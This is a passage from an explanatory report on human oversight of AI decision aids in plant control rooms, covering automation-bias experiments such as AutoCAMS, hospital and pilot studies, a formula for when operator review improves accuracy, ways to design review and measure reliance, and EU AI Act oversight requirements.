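Here *P* is the probability of the outcome, each *x* is a predictor and each β is its weight. The software adds predictors one at a time and drops any that do not improve the model enough. The other method is a Bayesian network, which can still make a prediction when some values are missing. This would be useful in a control room, because nobody knows an operator's response time until the operator responds.

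Abbas and colleagues tried a hidden Markov model, which infers an unobserved state, such as "about to fail", from a sequence of readings and actions. They report 95.8% accuracy in the third scenario, but they do not report a test on people whose data was not used to build the model. The inputs include process readings, so the model may partly detect that the plant is already in trouble. To show that it can predict human error, the researchers would need to test it on new people and compare it with a model that uses only process readings.

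### Two nuclear experiments

Evidence from outside this dataset also suggests that advice saves time. In a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues, summarised by Abbas and colleagues, 32 graduate students used a system that helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal event at a nuclear plant. Errors and decision time both fell by 25%, and the students reported a lower mental workload. The experiment did not measure situation awareness.

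*Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared several degrees of automation in a simulated task, controlling the water and steam in a nuclear plant's steam generator. Two of the more automated schemes, "consensual operation" and "high automation", had the best combined effectiveness. The formaldehyde adviser automates less, because it only recommends each step and the person carries it out.

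The steam-generator result fits the ethylene simulator study by Simonson and colleagues, in which a program that made most of the control moves reduced flaring. But a combined measure can improve even if one part of it gets worse. A plant deciding how much to automate should therefore look at speed, errors and awareness separately, especially if it expects the operator to take over when the automation fails.

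### From students to licensed operators

Testing students in a simulator can give a fair comparison of designs, because everyone has the same training and faces the same fault. It can also expose design mistakes before they reach a plant. For example, one participant pressed the emergency shutdown button when trying to close a display, because both buttons were blue.

The size of the benefit is harder to transfer to licensed operators, who have trained for much longer than an hour and may recognise a failed nitrogen supply from the trend alone. If they would take manual control within a minute anyway, an adviser could not save them 203 seconds. They may also spot poor advice sooner, or accept it more readily if the adviser has been right for months.

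As in the ethylene study, the participants knew that something would go wrong. On a real shift, the same fault might come after weeks of routine operation, while the operator is dealing with something else. Colleagues would also be there to question the diagnosis. Because all participants faced the faults in the same order, the weaker results in the third scenario may be partly due to tiredness.

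The ethylene study shows that experiments with qualified operators are possible, though they are usually small. To learn whether AI advice weakens operators' own diagnostic skill, researchers would have to follow the same operators for months and occasionally test them with the advice switched off.

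## What happens when the machine's advice is wrong

The formaldehyde experiment did not show whether people would follow an adviser that stayed wrong. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) planted a wrong diagnosis and recorded which readings each participant opened before accepting or rejecting it.

### The AutoCAMS task

AutoCAMS simulates the life-support system of a space capsule rather than a process plant, but its designers modelled the operator's work on that of a control room. Five subsystems control oxygen, nitrogen (which sets the cabin pressure), carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. They run automatically until something breaks. Nine faults can occur in the oxygen and nitrogen subsystems, including blocked valves, leaking valves and defective sensors.

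When a fault occurs, an alarm lights up and a clock starts. The participant has to find the cause and choose the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, and the participant controls the affected subsystem by hand until it is finished. If the repair is wrong, the alarm stays red and the participant has to keep controlling the subsystem by hand. Participants also have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on a symbol that appears about twice a minute.

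Tank levels, flows and trends stay hidden until the participant clicks on them, and then appear for ten seconds. The software logs every click, so the researchers could see which ones each person had checked. Two to four readings are enough to check most diagnoses. For the most complex faults, the participant also has to intervene in the system and watch the effect.

The first experiment had 56 engineering students. They spent a day learning to diagnose every fault by hand and passed a test on it. The researchers then assigned them at random to four groups of 14:

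| Group | What the aid did | What the participant did |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Nothing | Diagnosed the fault and managed it |
| Diagnosis | Named the fault | Planned and carried out the response |
| Diagnosis and actions | Named the fault and listed the actions | Carried out the actions |
| Automatic action | Named the fault, listed the actions and carried them out after confirmation | Checked and confirmed the diagnosis |

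The experiment had five 40-minute blocks with six faults each. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks. In the three middle blocks, the aids gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row. The fourth block then ended with an extra fault, which the aids diagnosed wrongly. The researchers had told the aided groups that their aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and had warned them to check every diagnosis before ordering a repair.

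### What the aids were worth when they were right

When the advice was correct, all three aided groups diagnosed about 100% of the faults correctly, compared with 91% for the unaided group. The automatic-action group was the fastest to order the correct repair, taking 20.9 seconds on average, while the other two aided groups took about 28 seconds. All three aids supplied the same diagnosis, so the automatic-action group apparently accepted it sooner. This group also reported the largest drop in workload and kept the oxygen level within range for longer.

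The extra automation had drawbacks even before the aid failed. On the most complex faults, the automatic-action group completed fewer checks than the others, mostly because its members left out the interventions. In the last block, without the aids, this group was slightly worse at stabilising the oxygen by hand than it had been at the start, while the other two aided groups had improved. All three aided groups diagnosed faults faster than at the start, so the decline was limited to the manual control that the aid had taken over.

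### The first wrong diagnosis

Of the 42 people with an aid, 18 followed its wrong diagnosis:

| Group | Misdiagnosed the extra fault |
|---|---|
| Unaided | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| Diagnosis | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Diagnosis and actions | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Automatic action | 5 of 14 (36%) |

The three aided groups differ by only one or two people, which is not significant, but they differ much more from the unaided group. At the unaided group's error rate, about three of the 42 aided participants would have got the fault wrong anyway, so the aid probably caused about 15 of the 18 errors.

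Of these 18 people, 11 had opened all the information they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. The other seven had left some of it unopened.

People who caught the mistake spent much longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, presumably because they noticed that something did not fit. Those who followed the wrong advice spent about as long as usual. A plant that logs which trends an operator opens would have recorded a complete review for each of the 11 commission errors.

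### Three routes to the same error

Manzey and colleagues distinguish three ways a person can come to accept wrong advice. The person may fail to check all the necessary information, may see the contrary evidence and discount it, or may look at the evidence without taking it in.

The researchers could tell from the click log who had not checked, but not which of the other two routes the remaining people had taken. In a second experiment, they therefore stopped the simulation as soon as each participant had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked which readings the person had opened and what those readings had shown.

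Eleven of the 88 participants followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened everything they needed. Four had opened it all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow had been normal, which would have fitted the wrong diagnosis, but it had been much too low. The remaining participant knew about the contradiction but followed the aid anyway and could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 who caught the mistake, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

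These answers depend on memory, so a participant might have noticed the low flow, decided the aid was right and then misremembered the reading. The unchanged viewing times in the first experiment make inattention more likely. Still, the second experiment's evidence for the third route comes from only four people.

The three routes have different consequences for a "review and confirm" button:

| Route | What a click on "confirm" hides | What might expose the error |
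|---|---|---|
| Not checking | The operator never opened a necessary reading | Keeping the button inactive until the operator has opened the readings |
| Discounting | The operator saw a conflict and overruled it | Asking the operator to explain any reading that does not fit |
| Looking without taking it in | The operator opened everything but did not register the conflict | Asking the operator to enter the reading, or what it should be if the diagnosis is right |

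Manzey and colleagues did not test such buttons, but their counts suggest that forcing people to open the readings would have prevented at most seven of the 18 errors in the first experiment and six of the 11 in the second. It might not have prevented even those, because someone who opens a trend only to unlock a button may pay little attention to it.

### How one failure changes trust and checking

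The second experiment also tested how experience with an aid affects its user. All 88 students, again from engineering courses, used the automatic-action aid. They received either five or 20 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one. Half of them had also met a wrong diagnosis at the very start of the session. The table shows how many followed the final wrong diagnosis:

| Correct diagnoses beforehand | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
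|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both groups | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

A single earlier failure cut the error rate by about three quarters. The researchers report *p* < 0.03, but an exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives about 0.05. The benefit is plausible, though its size is very uncertain.

The students in the longer sessions rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale after every block. Trust rose while the aid was right and fell sharply after one wrong diagnosis, to slightly below its starting level. For students who met the failure early, five correct diagnoses did not restore trust. Manzey and colleagues estimate that it took about 20. A second failure reduced trust again, but by less than the first.

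Students who had met an early failure checked more than the others throughout the session, even as their trust recovered. They opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others, and did not take significantly longer. A plant that surveyed only trust would have missed this lasting effect.

People can also keep following a system's advice after their trust in it falls. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies from outside process plants. In the one that deliberately introduced AI errors, people's trust ratings fell more than their reliance did. Few of the six measured what people did after an error.

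The researchers had expected a long run of correct advice to make people more careless, but people made no more errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after five. This is weak reassurance for a plant, because the longest sessions lasted about two hours and an operator may use the same aid for years. Even with the same kind of aid and no earlier failure, the error rate varied between experiments, with 36% of participants following the wrong diagnosis in the first and 20% in the second.

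### Training with failures

Two earlier experiments used an older version of AutoCAMS and had very different error rates. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in an experiment by Bahner, Hueper and Manzey. In the other experiment, described in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 74% of 23 engineering students followed one.

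The second of these experiments tested whether training should include failures. All the students received a warning that the aid could fail. For about half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter made sure that they knew. In the test, the aid missed two faults and then misdiagnosed the last fault.

The first time the aid missed a fault in the test, 80% of the students who had only received the warning failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed faults in training. Failing to act because the machine raised no alert is called an *omission error*. By the second missed fault, the rates were almost equal, at 22% and 18%, apparently because the warning-only group had learned more from the first miss than from the warning.

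However, the training did not protect students from the wrong diagnosis, which both groups followed about equally often. Before accepting earlier diagnoses, both groups had opened only about 60% of the relevant readings. Students trained on missed faults watched the system more closely when the aid gave no alert, but they trusted its diagnoses as much as before. Bahner and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment with the reverse result, in which wrong diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them watch more closely between alerts.

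In a plant, an operator who has seen a detector miss a leak may still accept the detector's wrong explanation of the next leak. Training therefore needs to show operators failures of each of the aid's functions, including both detection and explanation.

Skipped checks also mattered more in this experiment than in the later ones. About 80% of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had not opened all the readings they needed. On earlier faults, these students had opened an average of 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for those who caught the mistake. It might therefore have been possible to identify many of the students at risk from the click log before the aid failed, which could not have been done in the 2012 experiments.

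Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes, more pessimistically, that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, which affects novices and experts alike. This is compatible with the AutoCAMS results if "prevent" means "eliminate", since two of the 44 students who had already met a wrong diagnosis still accepted the next one.

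### Rejecting good advice

People who have seen a machine make a mistake may also reject its advice when it is right. Reluctance to use an algorithm that would improve one's decisions is called *algorithm aversion*, and it can cause many avoidable errors. Suppose an aid misdiagnoses one fault in 100. For every 100 faults, an operator who always followed it would make one wrong diagnosis, while an operator who ignored it and did as well as the unaided AutoCAMS group would make about nine and take longer over each fault.

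These errors are harder to notice than commission errors. If an operator rejects a correct diagnosis and finds the fault ten minutes later, the plant recovers and the incident may look like a success, so people may never ask how much sooner the repair could have started.

How much trust an aid loses probably depends on the kind of mistake it makes. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006), cited by Manzey and colleagues, found that people lose trust in an aid when it fails at tasks they find easy. An adviser that blames a pump that is plainly switched off could lose its users even if it is excellent at diagnosing difficult faults. If an adviser gives a wrong answer first and then corrects it, as the formaldehyde one did, operators could give up on it before they see the right answer.

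The AutoCAMS experiments provide little evidence about whether operators reject good advice after an aid has been wrong. In the first, the researchers removed the aid after its mistake, so participants received no further advice from it. In the second, students who had experienced a failure checked more without becoming significantly slower, which would be a desirable response in a plant.

It is also unclear whether distrust of one function spreads to others. Bahner and colleagues found that it stayed with the function that had failed, but they cite a 1996 study by Muir and Moray in which it spread. If it does spread, a detector with many false alerts could lead operators to ignore a good diagnostic adviser on the same screen.

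*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people at the United States Military Academy were less susceptible to automation bias than the general public. But it concludes that automation bias and algorithm aversion may need separate remedies, because reducing one does not automatically reduce the other. The evidence concerns military decisions, not plants, but a plant that measures only how often operators accept wrong advice could mistake general distrust for good judgement.

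### Misleading predictions in a hospital study

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a large experiment on wrong AI advice in hospital care. Morey, Rayo and Woods tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past cases and rated from 0 to 10 how concerned they were that the patient would need emergency care. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI prediction of the risk as a percentage, AI notes that highlighted relevant data, both or neither.

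*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers' own account, reports that participants did 53 to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96 to 120% worse with the most misleading ones.

A fall of more than 100% is possible because the researchers measured how well people told emergencies from other cases. If participants without AI rate their worry at 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, the difference is 3 points. A fall of 100% reduces the difference to zero, so the ratings no longer distinguish the two groups. A fall of 120% reduces it to −0.6, which means participants worry more about the patients who are safe than about the emergencies.

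Some of the misleading predictions concerned cases that participants handled easily on their own. The AI thus caused errors that participants would otherwise have avoided, as well as failing to help with hard cases. It also caused such errors for most of the AutoCAMS participants who went wrong. The nurses' data were already on the screen, so the effect can occur even when people do not have to click for each reading.

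Adding notes that highlighted data did not protect people from wrong predictions either. The notes made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Rayo says the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". Operators at Boxberg gave their highest rating to a chart that explains the detector's score, so a plant should test whether such a chart helps them reject a wrong alert.

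Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, describes a randomised study of clinicians in 13 American states. Accurate AI raised their diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. With explanations added, the biased AI still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, which was not significantly better than without them.

The nursing figures don't transfer directly to a control room. Most participants were students, and 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how far experience helps. They also judged past cases on a screen and could not examine the patient, whereas an operator can often send someone to look at the pump. The figures of 96 to 120% describe the most misleading predictions, not the average effect of using the tool.

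### The shortage of tests with plant operators

Published experiments that give wrong AI advice to professional plant operators appear to be rare, and recent nuclear research has mostly addressed other questions. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, describe a display that shows several possible diagnoses with a confidence level for each, whether the sensor readings are valid, and how much time remains before the reactor trips. These features could help an operator catch a wrong diagnosis, but the paper covers only the display's design and implementation. *Trustworthiness and Trust* (2025), from Idaho National Laboratory and Old Dominion University, reviews the literature on what makes people trust AI at nuclear plants.

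Wrong advice can also mislead professional pilots. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to respond to ice on the wings or tail. Correct advice improved their decisions, but with wrong advice they did worse than pilots who had no aid, even though they could feel how the aircraft was behaving. The harm was greater when the aid recommended an action as well as identifying the type of icing. Stein describes another simulator study in which pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, after saying beforehand that they would not. If an operator says in an interview that they would always check, that is therefore weak evidence of what they would do.

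Stein concludes that expertise reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Therefore, no single error rate measured among students, nurses or pilots can replace a test on the plant's own system.

Such tests are feasible. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear simulator, although they concerned how clearly displays show the workings of conventional automation. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) also used expert operators in a full-scale simulator to test the theory that more automation helps more when it works and does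 more harm when it fails. They found no such trade-off.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment had not properly tested what happens at failure. The "lumberjack effect" is the idea that a higher degree of automation leads to worse performance when the automation fails, just as taller trees fall harder. To settle the matter for AI advice, researchers would need to let qualified crews use an aid that is right for long enough that they rely on it, then have it give a convincing but wrong diagnosis of a fault that similar crews can identify unaided.

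## When human review improves reliability, and how to design it

An operator who reviews a machine's advice can correct its mistakes but can also overrule it when it is right. Review makes decisions more accurate only if operators correct more mistakes than they introduce.

### Corrections and mistaken overrulings

Let *a* be the probability that the aid is right, *c* the probability that the operator catches and corrects wrong advice, and *r* the probability that the operator wrongly overrules right advice. The final decision is right if the operator accepts right advice or corrects wrong advice:

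joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*c* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *ar*

Without review, accuracy is simply *a*. Review therefore helps only if:

(1 − *a*)*c* > *ar*

Suppose a diagnostic aid makes 1,000 diagnoses, of which 950 are right, and the operator corrects half of the 50 wrong ones. If the operator also overrules 2% of the right ones, review adds 25 correct decisions and removes 19, so accuracy rises from 95% to 95.6%. If the operator overrules 3%, review removes 28.5 on average, and accuracy falls to 94.65%. One percentage point has this effect because right diagnoses are 19 times as common as wrong ones.

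A more accurate aid leaves even less room for mistaken overrulings. The table assumes that the operator always corrects half of the wrong advice:

| Accuracy of the aid | Wrong answers per 1,000 | Corrections per 1,000 | Review helps if *r* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 100 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 50 | 25 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 10 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05% |

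Operators may also catch a smaller share of errors as the aid improves. The remaining mistakes are likely to be the hard ones, and people who rarely see a mistake have less reason to look for one. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) cites earlier work in which higher accuracy strengthened trust and made people more likely to accept errors.

Review can still improve on a fairly accurate aid if operators seldom reject good advice. In the first AutoCAMS experiment, aided participants corrected 57% of the aid's wrong diagnoses and diagnosed nearly every fault correctly when the aid was right. If an aid is right 18 times out of 19 (94.7%), review of that quality would raise accuracy to almost 98%.

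### What the formula leaves out

The two kinds of error rarely cost the same. If *L*₁ is the loss from acting on wrong advice, *L*₂ the loss from overruling right advice and *k* the cost of one review, then review pays for itself if:

(1 − *a*)*cL*₁ > *arL*₂ + *k*

Review can be well worth doing even when it lowers accuracy, as in the case above, where accuracy fell to 94.65%. If acting on a wrong diagnosis costs €50,000, overruling a right one costs €2,000 and the review itself costs €20, each review saves €1,250 on average and costs €77, including the average cost of overruling right diagnoses. If both errors cost €1,000, each review saves €25 and costs €48.50, so it loses money.

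Treating the review penalty *k* as fixed suits slow problems such as fouling. When a fault develops within minutes, it has time to get worse during the review, so *k* grows with every minute the operator spends. The formula also leaves out the operator's other duties, and an operator who checks one alert carefully may miss something on another screen.

The value of *c* is also easy to overestimate. An operator who can diagnose 90% of faults unaided won't necessarily catch 90% of the aid's errors, because the operator and the aid may rely on the same frozen sensor or confuse the same two faults. With an aid that is 95% accurate, catching 90% of its errors would add 4.5 percentage points, while catching 30% would add only 1.5. A plant therefore has to measure *c* on cases where the aid is wrong. For the same reason, a reading from an independent instrument can be more useful than a second person's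 opinion of the same trend.

The formula covers only the advice that an aid gives. When the aid misses a fault, it raises no alert to review, so reviewers still need to check random periods without alerts.

### What experiments on people working with AI found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In 2026, the same researchers published a larger analysis limited to generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. Both express differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations:

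| People with AI compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, AI therefore helped people, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Results varied widely between experiments, so neither average predicts what would happen at a particular plant. The lower figure for 2026 comes from only 171 results, because few of those experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

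If a plant would never let software act alone, the relevant comparison is between operators with and without the aid, and the results in the first row are encouraging. The second row matters when software could do the task itself, such as sorting maintenance messages, and the plant wants to know whether a person should check each one.

In the 2024 analysis, the outcome depended strongly on who was better at the task. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same interface and the same AI accuracy for different tasks:

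| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The review formula implies that people corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors with the birds, and more if they overruled any of its right answers. With the hotel reviews, by contrast, if they corrected half of its errors, they must also have overruled about 24% of its right answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, an experienced operator's review should help most with familiar faults and could do harm with faults the operator barely understands.

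People may also do better if they and the software handle different parts of the job. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and only three experiments assigned separate subtasks in advance. Those three showed a gain that was not statistically significant. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the two performed better alone. Other features of those experiments may explain this correlation. A plant could still try having the software search hundreds of signals while a field operator examines the pump, instead of asking both to diagnose the same trend.

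None of this is direct evidence about fault detectors. The 2026 analysis excluded simple predictive models and rule-based aids, and so would leave out many of the tools used in plants.

### Getting operators to judge for themselves

A useful remedy raises *c* without raising *r* so much that the plant loses the benefit. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants, none from process plants. The most common measure was how often people agreed with wrong advice, which reflects only *c*, so a remedy that made people suspicious of all advice would look successful.

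*Meeting failures in training.* In AutoCAMS, one early wrong diagnosis cut acceptance of a later wrong diagnosis from 20% to 5%. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people who first saw a system's strengths relied on it more and made more errors, while people who first saw its weaknesses made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. Training should therefore also include cases where the aid is right and the operator's first guess is likely to be wrong.

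Telling people that an AI can make mistakes may help too. In an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, 93 people used an AI dashboard to select job candidates. Those who had learned that the AI could err checked its recommendations more thoroughly, but stressing participants' responsibility for the decision made no significant difference. Many AutoCAMS participants, however, still followed the wrong diagnosis even though they had also received a warning.

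Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of delaying an AI's advice, in a study of 199 people who chose substitutes for ingredients in meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's answer, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. As a group, these arrangements reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than simple explanations or statements of uncertainty did. When the AI was right, all the approaches worked about equally well, so there was no sign that more checking led people to reject good advice. Participants liked the more demanding arrangements less, and people who enjoy thinking hard benefited more from them.

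Medical evidence is less favourable. Cabitza and colleagues had radiologists and cardiologists judge cases either before or after seeing the AI's answer. Seeing the AI's answer first improved accuracy but made doctors more likely to follow it when it was wrong. Doctors who judged first sometimes clung to their own answer, or trusted the AI too much after it agreed with them. Judging first can therefore raise both *c* and *r*.

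Control-room software must show the alert, but it can delay showing its diagnosis. The operator would see the abnormal readings, enter a suspected cause or "don't know", and then see the software's suggestion. This suits problems that leave at least several minutes for a decision. Cao and colleagues found that people under time pressure followed AI suggestions more closely, so the extra step might help little when the operator has to rush.

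### Readings, uncertainty and explanations

*Showing raw readings.* An operator can't catch an error without evidence that contradicts it, so the readings should be easy to reach. But the nursing study showed that displaying them is not enough. In Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, people checked less when a dashboard gave each candidate one matching score than when it showed separate scores, though the single score did not make their decisions worse. This modestly supports displaying the individual signals beside the overall anomaly score in a plant.

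CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI output against other sources, such as vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and human senses. This guards against failures that the operator and the AI share.

*Stating uncertainty.* In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference to the performance of people and AI together. Confidence may be more useful for deciding which advice a person should review. Suppose the adviser in the first example is confident about 800 of its 1,000 diagnoses and gets 99% of them right. Of the other 200, it gets 79% right, so its overall accuracy is still 95%. The operator corrects half of the wrong advice and overrules 3% of the right advice:

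| What the operator reviews | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.0% |
| All 1,000 diagnoses | 94.65% |
| The 200 uncertain diagnoses | 96.6% |

Reviewing the uncertain cases corrects 21 errors and introduces about five, whereas reviewing the confident cases would correct four and introduce about 24.

This works only if the stated confidence matches the actual share of right answers, which the data scientist can check by grouping past diagnoses by confidence. The eight confident errors would also escape review, and one could involve a dangerous fault that was missing from the training data. A plant should therefore have a person review advice when confidence is low or a mistake would be serious.

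Most of the experiments Romeo and Conti discuss on explaining AI recommendations are discouraging. Offering explanations in several formats did not significantly help people detect wrong recommendations. Complex explanations added mental effort, and very simple ones were especially misleading when the AI was wrong. In a study of 92 radiologists, heatmaps that marked suspicious areas improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the heatmaps tended to encourage overdiagnosis.

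In an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues with 731 people solving mazes, explanations reduced overreliance when they made a hard answer easier to check. This suggests that operators would benefit from an explanation they can verify, such as "bearing temperature is 7 °C above the second sensor", but not from "the model gave this signal a weight of 0.6".

Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations in their 2024 analysis, but in their 2026 analysis, AI improved people's performance more, compared with working alone, when it explained its advice. The 2026 result does not show that people caught more of the AI's errors. If an AI is usually right, explanations that merely persuade people to accept its advice will raise their average score, but they will also persuade people to accept wrong advice.

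### Practice without the aid and planted errors

Operators need diagnostic skill to recognise a wrong diagnosis, and manual skill to run the plant if the aid fails. CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills. In AutoCAMS, the group with the most automation became slightly worse at manual control within one session.

Studies of expertise indirectly support regular unaided practice. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were right only 19.8% of the time and the most experienced 45.5%. A separate study of 210 nurses and physicians found that those specifically trained in wound care were less likely to accept wrong advice about wounds. Both studies compared people with different backgrounds, so they don't show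 how many hours of unaided practice an operator needs.

The most direct way to measure *c* is to deliberately give reviewers some wrong advice. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, used this method in a simulated nuclear control room for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The 31 participants were novices who received course credit. In each scenario, they had to approve or reject the automation's output at each of 45 steps. The output was wrong at six of those steps, for example reporting an open valve as shut.

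Reviewers' accuracy depends on the kind of error. In 20 of the steps, participants only had to reject any suggested change in power above 50 megawatts a minute, and their accuracy was 97%. Comparing a number with a limit is much easier than noticing that a plausible diagnosis does not fit the trends. A plant should insert errors that its aid could really make, preferably taken from the plant's own records.

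The test also needs enough cases. If operators catch five of ten planted errors, the 95% range for *c* is about 19 to 81%, which narrows to about 40 to 60% if they catch 50 of 100. Measuring *r* is harder because the limit is so low. Even if operators accept all of 100 correct diagnoses, *r* could be as high as about 3%, which would be enough to make review harmful in the first example. A plant will usually have to combine results from several crews to get enough cases.

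Planted errors belong in a simulator or in a replay of archived data, where nobody can act on them in the real plant. They should also be rare, because an operator who finds six errors in an hour will expect more and will probably check more carefully than on a quiet night shift.

### Measuring reliance from logs

The simplest statistic in a log is the share of advice that operators accept, but it says little about the quality of their review. In this example, operators A and B each receive the same 1,000 diagnoses and overrule 44 of them. Operator A overrules mostly wrong advice, while B might as well be choosing at random:

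| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 931 | 908 |
| Overruled right advice | 19 | 42 |
| Accepted wrong advice | 25 | 48 |
| Corrected wrong advice | 25 | 2 |
| Share of advice accepted | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| Joint accuracy | 95.6% | 91.0% |

To fill in such a table, the software has to store the advice exactly as the operator saw it, along with the operator's decision, and an engineer has to add the true cause later. The engineer should check a random sample of accepted advice as well as the disputed cases, since accepted mistakes may otherwise never be found. Ideally, the engineer doesn't know what the operator decided.

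If operators record a judgement before seeing the advice, the log can also show how far it moved them. For a numerical setting, researchers use the *weight of advice*:

weight = (final setting − first setting) / (advice − first setting)

Suppose an operator plans to open a valve to 50%, the aid recommends 60%, and the operator then chooses 58%. The operator has moved 8 of the 10 percentage points toward the recommendation, so the weight given to the advice is 0.8. A weight of 0 means the operator ignored the advice, and 1 means the operator fully accepted it. Whether 0.8 was sensible depends on which setting was right.

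*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* calls automation bias weak when people follow a machine without checking, and strong when they follow it despite knowing the contrary evidence. A log showing that the operator never opened the trend points to the weak form, but a log showing that they opened it does not prove the strong form, because they may not have taken the reading in.

Watkins and colleagues define dependence as the share of steps in which a person followed the automation's recommendation. For two of their four task types, however, their formula measures accuracy, because it counts both the right advice that people accepted and the wrong advice that they rejected. In the 17 checking steps, two of which contained wrong advice, a participant who accepted everything would score 88% on "dependence", and one who rejected only the two errors would score 100%. The high dependence they report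 for these tasks therefore shows that people were usually right, and may even reflect good checking.

Trust questionnaires cannot replace such logs. In the same experiment, correlations between trust and dependence ranged from −0.15 to 0.26, and none was statistically significant. With about 30 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate relationship, but a plant could not use scores like these to predict who would accept a wrong diagnosis. Romeo and Conti report a similar mismatch among radiologists, who rated AI advice as lower in quality than human advice but relied on it anyway.

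Questionnaires are nevertheless the usual method in control-room research. In *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025) analysed 25 recent studies in depth, two of them from the chemical sector. Twelve studies addressed trust, typically through questionnaires and interviews, but Mancuso and colleagues conclude that researchers seldom measure trust rigorously. Only 11 of the 25 studies involved users in the assessment. Questionnaires are still useful because operators can explain why they dislike a tool, which logs cannot show.

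### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The article names automation bias, and according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the provider has to enable users to be aware of it.

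Only some plant tools are high-risk under the Act. Its list of high-risk uses, as adopted in 2024, includes safety components in the management and operation of water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. A model that helps protect a water network from dangerous pressure could qualify, but a detector that only advises engineers when to clean a heat exchanger probably would not. The entry covering these utilities does not name refineries or chemical works, but a tool there could fall under the separate rules for AI in regulated products. Cooley notes that a 2026 amendment also clarified the Act's scope, so a plant needs to check the current text for each tool.

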